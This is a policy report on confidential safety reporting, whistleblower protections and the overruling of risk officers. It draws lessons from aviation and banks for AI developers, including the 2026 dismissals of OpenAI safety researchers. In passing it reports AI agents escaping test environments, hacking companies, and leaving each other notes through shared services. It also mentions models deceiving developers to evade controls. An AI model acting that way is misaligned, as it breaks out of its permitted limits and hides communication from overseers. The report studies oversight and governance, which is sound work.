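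Investigators found that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975. A pilot who used it had to admit a mistake to the agency that could suspend his licence, and many pilots did not trust it. The FAA concluded that the programme would work much better if NASA received and analysed the reports, because this would protect the anonymity of everyone involved and so bring in more information (FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*). NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish pilots. It took over in April 1976, and the FAA still provides most of the funding.

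### How a report moves through the system

Suppose a co-pilot misreads a new approach chart and descends 500 feet too low before the captain notices. The flight lands safely.

1. She sends NASA a report. Air traffic controllers, flight attendants, maintenance technicians and ground staff can also report, whether they took part in an event or only saw it, as the FAA explains.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and decide how urgent it is. If it describes an accident or a crime, they pass it to the authorities with her name attached.
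3. An analyst may phone her to ask, for instance, which part of the chart confused her.
4. NASA removes her name, her airline's name and other identifying details. It returns the strip from the top of the form, which carries her contact details, as proof that she reported, and then destroys the original. Boldmethod, a website for pilots, describes these steps.
5. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert to someone who can fix it, such as the office that publishes the chart. The edited report may also go into a public database.

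NASA cannot order anyone to change the chart. The people who receive its alerts decide what to do about them.

The FAA cannot use the report to discipline the co-pilot (NASA, 2021). If the FAA learns about the descent some other way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will waive the fine or suspension if she reported within 10 days, her mistake was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts and cases that call her competence into question get no protection.

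This immunity covers only penalties from the FAA. Her airline could still discipline her if the captain told her manager. Many American airlines also run their own confidential programmes, which give staff further incentives to report.

### What voluntary reports can show

The system received its millionth report in March 2012, when it was taking in more than 60,000 a year, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012). The total had passed 1.3 million by May 2017, and by the end of that decade the system was receiving nearly 100,000 reports a year. Linda Connell, the programme's director in 2012, said that NASA had never violated a reporter's confidentiality.

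Connell credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. A fatal crash in 1974, in which the pilots had been chatting during their approach, had already shown the danger. Reports can show how a hazard arises in ordinary work, often before it kills anyone. A pilot can describe details that radar does not record, such as two charts that looked alike or a warning light that was easy to miss.

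The reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs. If NASA received 40 reports of low approaches at one airport and 10 at another, the first airport might be more dangerous, it might have four times as many flights, or its pilots might report more because they worry more about FAA penalties. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* also notes that reports give the reporter's subjective view of events.

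The same would be true in AI. Five reports of escaped agents from one developer and none from another could mean that the first has worse controls, or that its staff trust the reporting system more. Officials who ranked developers by the number of reports could therefore penalize a company because its employees reported incidents more honestly.

### Four ways to report a danger

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An engineer who spotted such a connection before anything went wrong could report it confidentially without accusing anyone of misconduct, as a pilot would report a confusing chart. Other developers could then check their own test environments.

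If her manager told her to hide the connection, she might take her evidence to a prosecutor as a whistleblower. If the models then caused serious harm, the company might be legally required to report the incident. She could also call the company's hotline and hope that whoever answered had enough influence to stop the test.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | Main purpose | Protection for the person |
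|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Any worker to an independent body | Learn about hazards and honest mistakes | The body removes names, and a regulator may waive penalties |
| Whistleblowing | A worker to an authority or the public | Expose wrongdoing or a neglected danger | Laws against retaliation, usually after the employer has acted |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A company to a government agency | Inform the authorities about defined events | Depends on separate laws, since the company makes the report |
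| Internal hotline | A worker to the company | Let the company fix a problem | Company policy and sometimes anonymity |

AI developers and lawmakers have concentrated on the last three.

### California's protections

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred developers from retaliating against certain employees who report either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

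The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist who tests models for dangerous knowledge would probably qualify, but an engineer in the sales department who came across the results might not. Other California laws protect a wider range of workers who report illegal conduct. ASRS also accepts reports from workers outside safety roles, such as baggage handlers.

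SB 53 also requires large developers to let protected employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Directors therefore do not have to rely entirely on the chief executive to tell them about concerns. However, the developer runs the channel and investigates itself, and SB 53 does not require it to warn competitors about what it finds.

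An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees, but a dismissed researcher may wait years for a judgment.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might fit that category, though a developer could dispute each part of the definition.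 A near miss like the one six weeks before the TWA crash could easily fall outside it.

From 2027 the state must publish anonymized annual summaries of incident reports. These summaries may help researchers spot patterns, but annual publication is too slow to warn other developers about a flaw that agents are already exploiting.

### Federal bills

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

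The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close part of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. It would therefore cover a much wider group of people than SB 53 does.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills that month, and this may have been one of them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets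 in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside verification. It would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. These duties would fall on companies, so an employee's observation would reach the government only if her employer passed it on or she became a whistleblower.

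### Developers' own channels

In 2024 OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). That October it published its policy on raising concerns, and in mid-2025 it was still the only one of the five developers to have published such a policy in full. Outsiders can check a published policy to see whether it allows reports to the government and who investigates complaints about senior executives.

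In its May 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board if the report was about the officer's own conduct. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These protections are useful, but reports usually go to an executive who helps run the business.

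Employees have had reason to doubt OpenAI's earlier reporting arrangements. Staff had no confidential way to share information with the investigators looking into Altman's 2023 dismissal, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

OpenAI's incident disclosure framework of September 2026 serves a different purpose, because it covers what the company tells outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations whose systems they affected. But the company makes these disclosures itself, so an employee who thought it had overlooked or played down an incident would still need another channel for reporting it.

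### The missing third party

AI appears to have no equivalent of ASRS. In 2025 the European Commission opened a confidential online tool for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, but the Commission can also penalise developers, as the FAA could penalise pilots in 1975. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential details. This can help an insider decide whether a worry is serious, but the nonprofit has no official standing and cannot grant immunity.

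In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed part of such a system in an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They did not specify who would run that organisation or how it would warn other developers.

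Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. Published summaries do not make clear whether individual employees could use it or who would remove their names from the reports.

NASA was brought in to receive aviation safety reports because pilots feared the regulator, whereas an AI researcher has more to fear from her employer. Having a neutral body receive reports instead of a regulator would therefore do little for her unless the law also stopped the company from punishing her or trying to identify her. It could still help with developers, which are more likely to tolerate a reporting system if its reports cannot be used to sue them.

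### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the firings.

Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning is hidden. Many current models write out intermediate steps, which gives monitors a chance to spot harmful plans. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni said OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own draft.

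Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The staff found disappearing messages turned on in some of their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later the company fired all three researchers. They and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information to The Information.

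Each of the three described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

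OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved app, but using it was not the only reason. She also said Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

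OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It may have legitimate reasons for this, including protecting employees' privacy and keeping the information secret. But without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a serious breach, used a minor one as a pretext, or applied a rule that staff did not know about. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to provide them by 13 November, and the company does not appear to have published a reply.

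On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and allow open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked for written rules for working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

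Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable even if the dismissals were justified, because staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure they will avoid it.

### How an aviation-style system would have treated them

ASRS protects reports to NASA but not a pilot's private conversations with an expert at another organisation, so a similar scheme for AI developers would not have covered the Signal chats with Greenblatt. Korbak had to talk to METR's investigators to do his job, and he needed a rule stating which subjects he could discuss and on which app.

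Anthropic has since provided a version of such a rule. When it gave METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of models). The rule makes a mistake less likely, but it also stops employees from sharing information about the subject that most worried Balesni.

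Balesni could have used an aviation-style system to report his concern that new designs might leave monitors with less reasoning to read. Analysts could then have asked staff at other developers whether they were seeing the same trend. There would have been no chats between Balesni and Greenblatt about the concern for OpenAI's investigators to look for. The law would need to override confidentiality agreements for such reports, because otherwise sending one could be grounds for dismissal.

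OpenAI could still have acted if it had separate evidence that someone had deliberately passed secrets to an unauthorised person. The FAA can likewise punish deliberate violations, provided it does not use the pilot's report to do so. A reporting system for AI developers with the same exception would have separated reporting a danger from the alleged misconduct, though it would not have settled who was right in October.

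SB 53 could protect the warnings the three gave managers at OpenAI, if they held covered jobs and reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger. It probably does not protect what they told Greenblatt, because METR and Redwood are not among the recipients the law lists.

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack are a much better fit for the aviation model. They had noticed a practical hazard in how the company ran its tests. An independent body could have passed a warning to OpenAI's board and, with the company's name removed, to other developers.

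### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The main objection to confidential safety reporting in AI development is that reports would contain valuable secrets, or instructions that a criminal could use. A report about a confusing approach chart is of little use to a rival airline, whereas a report about a new training method might save a competitor months of work.

But a warning often needs much less detail than the report behind it. When OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 that agents were leaving each other notes, an alert could have read: "Agents in supposedly isolated tests may communicate through shared software services. Check whether yours can write to one." This alert would have revealed nothing about how OpenAI trains its models and would not have given an attacker a working exploit. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so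 an alert in May might have prompted it to search them about two months earlier.

Reports are harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps a few dozen people at a developer know about a particular test. A manager might recognise the event even in a carefully edited account and guess who reported it. Because there are so few frontier developers, rivals might also guess which company was involved. The receiving body could combine similar reports or leave out the date, and send urgent alerts only to developers' security teams instead of publishing them. Each step would make the public database less useful to researchers.

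Sometimes warning others about a hazard also reveals a company's secret. Balesni was concerned that a new design could make models more capable while hiding more of their reasoning. Competitors would still learn from an alert that the approach was promising, even if it left out the company and the technical details. After The Information's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried publicly about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Broad alerts about such concerns could do harm, and a confidential report to a regulator or to assessors who have agreed to keep secrets would be safer.

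The receiving body would also briefly hold unedited reports from several developers, which would make it an attractive target for theft. It could limit the damage from a theft by destroying the originals once analysts have finished with them, as NASA does. The returned strip would give the employee proof of when she reported, which she might need if her employer later dismissed her.

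## Why formally independent risk officers were overruled

Confidential reporting helps when the people in charge do not know about a hazard. At four large banks, senior people knew or employed staff whose job was to tell them, but the warnings changed too little. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, HBOS needed a rescue the same year, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a single client in 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Official or commissioned investigations have covered all four. The important facts in each case are the formal position of the risk staff, what they said, who overrode them and what followed.

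### Lehman Brothers

Lehman, a New York investment bank, decided in 2006 to put much more of its own money into property and into loans to heavily indebted companies. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had a strong formal position. She sat on the risk committee with the bank's top executives, and the committee had to decide what to do whenever Lehman exceeded its firm-wide risk limit. Lehman told its regulator, its board and the credit rating agencies that this limit was a meaningful constraint.

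In late 2006 Lehman raised the limit for the following year from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Antoncic had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. To justify the higher figure, Lehman changed how it calculated the limit. The old method would have produced a limit several hundred million dollars lower. Antoncic also wanted to keep a cap on the size of any one loan deal, and Alex Kirk, who ran the loan business, agreed with her. But Lehman had lost some large deals because of the cap, and three senior executives, including the chief executive, Richard Fuld, overruled them both.

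In May 2007 Lehman agreed to help buy Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings, for about $22 billion. Its risk managers later said they had minimal input into the decision. Lehman took on about $2.3 billion of equity, which it hoped to resell quickly. It left this stake out of its risk calculation for almost three months while staff worked out how to measure it. With the stake included, Lehman would have been over its risk limit for much of that time. It raised the limit to $3.5 billion in September and later to $4 billion.

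Lehman's regular stress tests, which estimated its losses in a crisis, also left out commercial property and private equity. In 2008 staff ran an experimental test that included these investments. They accounted for $7.4 billion of a possible $9.4 billion loss, but nobody showed the result to senior management.

Lehman replaced Antoncic in 2007 with its chief financial officer, Chris O'Meara. Financial Training Partners, a training company, notes that she had resisted a higher limit before she was replaced and that her successor had no risk management experience. Press reports before the bankruptcy attributed her removal to her opposition. That explanation is plausible, but the order of events does not prove it.

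An examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court found that Lehman's executives had regularly disregarded or overruled the bank's risk controls. But he found no good grounds for suing them over this, because the limits were the bank's own policy and no law required it to obey them. He also did not blame the directors, who knew that Lehman was taking more risk and told him they had supported the strategy. However, management had not told them that it was ignoring the cap on single deals, and some said they would have wanted to know.

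### HBOS

Paul Moore ran the department that checked whether HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 from Halifax and Bank of Scotland, followed financial regulations. In 2004 he warned that the bank's controls had not kept up with its sales culture. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him that year during a reorganisation, and HBOS gave the top risk job to a manager whose background was in sales.

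By 1 October 2008, HBOS would soon be unable to pay its debts and had to ask the Bank of England for emergency funding, according to Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*. Moore made his allegations public a few months later. Crosby, who had become deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, denied them and resigned from that post. An opinion column in The Herald later argued that the regulator should have listened to Moore in 2004.

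The evidence for Moore is weaker than this sequence suggests. KPMG investigated his claims in 2005 and rejected them, and the regulator accepted its conclusions, although KPMG was also HBOS's auditor and so hardly disinterested. But Moore's department dealt mainly with how the bank sold products to the public. The parliamentary commission that investigated the collapse estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding (UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013)). If HBOS had acted on every complaint about its branches, it would probably still have made the bad property loans. Moore's supporters can fairly reply that an excessive appetite for growth caused both the sales problems and the bad loans.

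The commission found that the operating divisions had more authority than the central risk staff. Successive heads of risk had little experience of risk work, and they knew that their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank, which gave them a reason to avoid conflict with other divisions. The rotating chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar incentive.

HBOS had the usual committees and reports. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2013) quotes the commission's description of the bank's board as "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose". The Irish Times' *MPs urge executive bans for HBOS failure* reports that the commission held HBOS's chairman and two former chief executives primarily responsible. The commission's chairman was surprised that the authorities had punished only Peter Cummings, who had run the bank's corporate lending.

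### Silicon Valley Bank

For most of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had no chief risk officer to overrule. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left the company in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to a shareholder filing reported by Insurance Journal (2023). The board's risk committee reportedly met 18 times that year, up from seven in 2021. Such frequent meetings would have counted in SVB's favour on Ellul and Yerramilli's index of risk management.

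SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In April 2022 its modelled interest-rate risk exceeded its own limit. The bank responded by assuming that depositors would leave their money for longer. The measured risk fell, although SVB still held the same bonds and owed the same deposits. In March 2023 depositors withdrew their money much faster than any of its models had assumed, and the bank failed within days.

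Most of the known warnings came from government supervisors, who had 31 unresolved findings against SVB when it failed. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote in his letter introducing its review of the failure (Federal Reserve, 2023) that SVB's directors had not held senior leaders accountable. He also blamed supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

The vacancy was a bad sign, but it probably did not cause the collapse. SVB bought most of its bonds in 2020 and 2021, when Izurieta was chief risk officer, and there seems to be no public account of what she told her colleagues about them. A new officer in May 2022 might have stopped the change to the model or insisted on protection against further rate rises, but would still have inherited the bonds.

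The Fed was also partly judging its own staff. In March 2026 it confirmed that it had hired a third party to review the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

### Credit Suisse

The investment firm Archegos managed the fortune of one trader, Bill Hwang. Credit Suisse sold it swaps, contracts that let Archegos profit from rising share prices without paying the full price of the shares. Archegos deposited collateral to protect the bank in case Archegos could not cover its losses. In 2019 Archegos complained that a rival bank required less collateral, and Credit Suisse cut the standard collateral on its swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%.

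Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of directors, describes how two groups of risk staff monitored Archegos, a client of the bank. One group worked inside the business unit that served Archegos. The other, credit risk management, was independent of the business and set limits on how much the bank could lose.

By late July 2020, a stress test showed a possible loss of $828 million on Archegos, against a limit of $250 million. The business asked risk staff to replace the test, called "Severe Equity Crash", with a milder one called "Bad Week", and they agreed. Even under the milder test, the possible loss was nearly double the limit.

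The credit analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the risk team inside the business was understaffed and led by a salesman who was still learning the job. The previous head had died that February, and his replacement had spent several years selling the bank's services to Archegos. The supervisor agreed, and when the two followed up, the team said it was making progress.

In September a committee co-chaired by the investment bank's chief risk officer discussed Archegos. The committee set no deadline for bringing the client back under its limits, and did not discuss Archegos again for nearly six months. In its next annual review of the client, credit risk management lowered Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising one of the client's limits to $50 million, five times the normal maximum for a client with the new rating. It also doubled the stress-test limit to $500 million.

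In February 2021, Credit Suisse's risk staff wanted another $1 billion in collateral from Archegos. The business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked Archegos for $750 million instead and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already had at the bank. In March, both risk groups approved payments of $2.4 billion back to Archegos, which defaulted a week after the last payment. The chief risk officer for all of Credit Suisse could not recall having heard of Archegos until two days before the default.

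Paul, Weiss found no fraud or bad intent, but it found that the bank's systems had identified the danger and that employees with the necessary information had failed to act on it. According to Bloomberg, Credit Suisse removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* criticised the bank for paying the law firm, whose report largely validated the bank's initial response. That is a reason for caution about the findings, although the report harshly criticises both the risk department and the business.

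### How the overruling worked

These cases involve at least five mechanisms, and a rule that protects the risk officer's job deals with only some of them.

| Mechanism | Clear example | What job protection could do |
|---|---|---|
| Executives leave risk staff out of a decision | Lehman and Archstone | Little, unless the deal needs the risk officer's approval |
| Managers raise a limit, or change how they measure it, once they reach it | Lehman, SVB and Credit Suisse | Make it safer to refuse or to tell the board |
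| The bank leaves the post empty | SVB | Nothing, because nobody holds the job |
| Colleagues defer to a unit or client that brings in money | HBOS and Credit Suisse | Help only if the officer's promotion does not depend on that unit |
| Risk staff do not press their objections | Credit Suisse | Remove one reason for silence |

Raising a limit can be justified. A bank that has doubled its capital can afford larger losses, just as an AI developer with better safeguards may be able to release a more capable model. The timing of a change and the reason for it help show whether it is justified. Lehman and SVB both changed a calculation in the direction that suited them, and Credit Suisse raised Archegos's limits as the client's creditworthiness fell. The same questions about timing and reasons apply to Anthropic, which narrowed a security standard shortly before it announced Claude Opus 4.

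Credit Suisse is the strongest evidence that independent reporting lines may not solve the problem. Its credit risk staff did not answer to the business, and the report does not describe any executive ordering them to accept the risk. Senior risk managers gave their junior colleagues too little support and adopted the business's arguments, including the fear that a sudden demand for collateral would damage the relationship with the client. Boeing's delegated staff also failed to use their authority after the 2012 simulator test.

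Protection from dismissal might have made these risk officers bolder, but it would not have given them a deadline. A deadline could have helped at Credit Suisse. If the bank had automatically refused new trades from any client that stayed over its limit for 30 days, the business would have had to argue for an exception, and risk staff could have blocked the trades without taking any action.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

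When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they used a stronger formal power than any of the banks' risk officers had. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him (GeekWire).

The directors told the public very little about why they had removed Altman. Their announcement accused him of a lack of candour towards the board, but O'Brien (2023), reporting the next day, could give no specific example. People who formally ranked below the directors or had no vote then overruled them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI department, according to Good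 Morning America. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his removal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

One explanation is that staff and investors had too much power for Altman's dismissal to stand. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and could supply the computing power to develop it further, so employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was credible. It might have made no difference if the directors had explained their decision better.

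Others put more weight on the board's silence. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had provided no written evidence for their allegations. Emmett Shear, the board's newly appointed interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to resign for much the same reason. In 2024 Helen Toner, a director who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had published examples on the first day, some employees might have hesitated before signing.

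The two accounts are compatible. Staff could force the board to back down because they had somewhere else to go, and the board's silence gave even those with no strong loyalty to Altman a reason to join in. Shear's reported threat is the best evidence that the silence mattered apart from the staff's other options, since he had only just arrived and owed his job to the directors. But the directors never explained themselves, so nobody can know whether an explanation would have been enough.

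According to OpenAI, WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people in an investigation for a committee of the new board. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes, but 9to5Mac (2024) pointed out that it did not explain the loss of trust. Toner's account may be consistent with the summary, because a director can stop believing what a chief executive tells her about safety procedures without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. Outsiders would need the full report to judge how far safety was involved.

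Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the crisis, said the investigation had found that the previous directors acted in good faith but did not anticipate some of the instability that followed (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024)). That criticism suggests that before a board removes a chief executive, it needs evidence it can publish, a successor who has seen the evidence and accepts it, and an estimate of how many people will leave. Bank directors face less danger from a mass departure, because traders who leave cannot take the bank's licence and deposits with them.

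### Signs of effective independence

Lehman's organisation chart would have reassured an outsider in 2006, and so would Credit Suisse's in 2020. A better test would look for traces that a working safety function leaves behind. The four cases suggest these:

- **Decisions that changed after a challenge.** Rosenbacke and colleagues already want developers to publish how many decisions changed. The record should also show what the safety staff asked for, not just what they got. Credit Suisse could have reported that a challenge in February 2021 produced $500 million in collateral, which sounds impressive until one learns that risk staff had wanted $1 billion.
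- **Overrides recorded with reasons.** When an executive goes ahead against advice, the record would name her, reproduce the objection in the objector's own words and explain why she disagreed. It would go to the board. Raising a threshold that a model has already reached would count as an override.
- **The careers of objectors.** Someone outside management would compare what happens to staff in the two years after a formal objection with what happens to colleagues of similar rank. One transfer, such as Antoncic's, can have an innocent explanation, whereas six out of seven would be hard to explain away.
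- **The time that posts stay empty.** A developer would publish the dates on which each senior safety post lost its holder and gained a permanent successor. This is the easiest sign to check, and SVB would have failed on it long before its depositors left.

Some of these signs can mislead on their own. A company could raise its count of changed decisions by recording trivial ones, or have few overrides because its staff have stopped objecting. Safety staff can also be wrong, so a developer that never overruled them would probably be holding back some safe and useful models. It helps to read the signs together. Few objections would be much more worrying alongside long vacancies and a string of departures than in a team whose members stay and are promoted.

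None of the five developers appears to publish all four, and most publish none. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after a challenge | Announces some pauses, but not who asked for them | No count | No count |
| Overrides with reasons | No record, but promises to disclose if it relaxes safeguards because of a competitor | Explains in Risk Reports why it is going ahead, but not whom it overruled | No record |
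| Careers of objectors | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Time that posts stay empty | Announces some appointments | Announced the 2024 handover between Responsible Scaling Officers | Not published |

Anthropic comes closest to recording the reasons for overrides. Its Risk Reports could serve as that record if each one included the strongest internal objection to the release and the company's reply. OpenAI could start counting the decisions that its safety staff changed, beginning with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra if they were responsible for it.

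Outsiders reconstruct the careers of OpenAI's safety staff from news reports and social media. These sources cover dramatic events, such as the dismissals of October 2026, but miss people who objected and stayed. A company cannot publish personnel files, and even an anonymous figure might identify someone on a small team. It could instead let an outside reviewer read the files and report only whether objectors fared worse than their colleagues.

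### The missing survivors

Investigators study banks that collapse and rarely look as closely at banks that overruled their risk officer and made a profit. The four cases therefore cannot show how often overruling leads to failure.

Suppose executives overrule the risk officer at 90 of 100 banks, and five of the 100 then fail through bad luck. Investigators would probably find an overruled risk officer at four or five of the failed banks. They might conclude that overruling risk officers causes banks to fail, even though it had no effect in this example.

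Lehman had survived earlier downturns, and had done well by taking more risk while its competitors retreated. Anyone who had urged caution then would have looked timid, and Fuld's team had some reason in 2007 to expect the same strategy to work again. Hindsight adds to the problem, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one accurate warning from all those that proved wrong.

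Archegos allows a slightly fairer comparison, because several banks dealt with the same client. Credit Suisse lost more than $5.5 billion and Nomura nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*, while some others lost little or nothing. But those banks had no reason to publish an account as detailed as Credit Suisse's. They may have had stronger risk officers, held more collateral or just sold their shares a day earlier.

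The cases show that people with formal authority over risk can lose the argument in several ways, some of which involve no bullying or dishonesty. To find out how much this matters at AI developers, someone would have to record objections and overrides when they happen, before anyone knows how the release turns out. After a few years, an outside researcher could compare how often serious incidents followed releases that went ahead over an objection and releases that nobody opposed. The comparison would work only if developers also shared records of releases that went well.

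## What external scorecards say about AI developers' governance

No developer yet publishes a full record of objections and overrides, so outsiders comparing developers' governance must rely mostly on published documents. Several organisations use these documents to score developers. The most detailed scores come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. A third project, AI Lab Watch, has not been updated since September 2025.

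### How the graders work

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on 7 July. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

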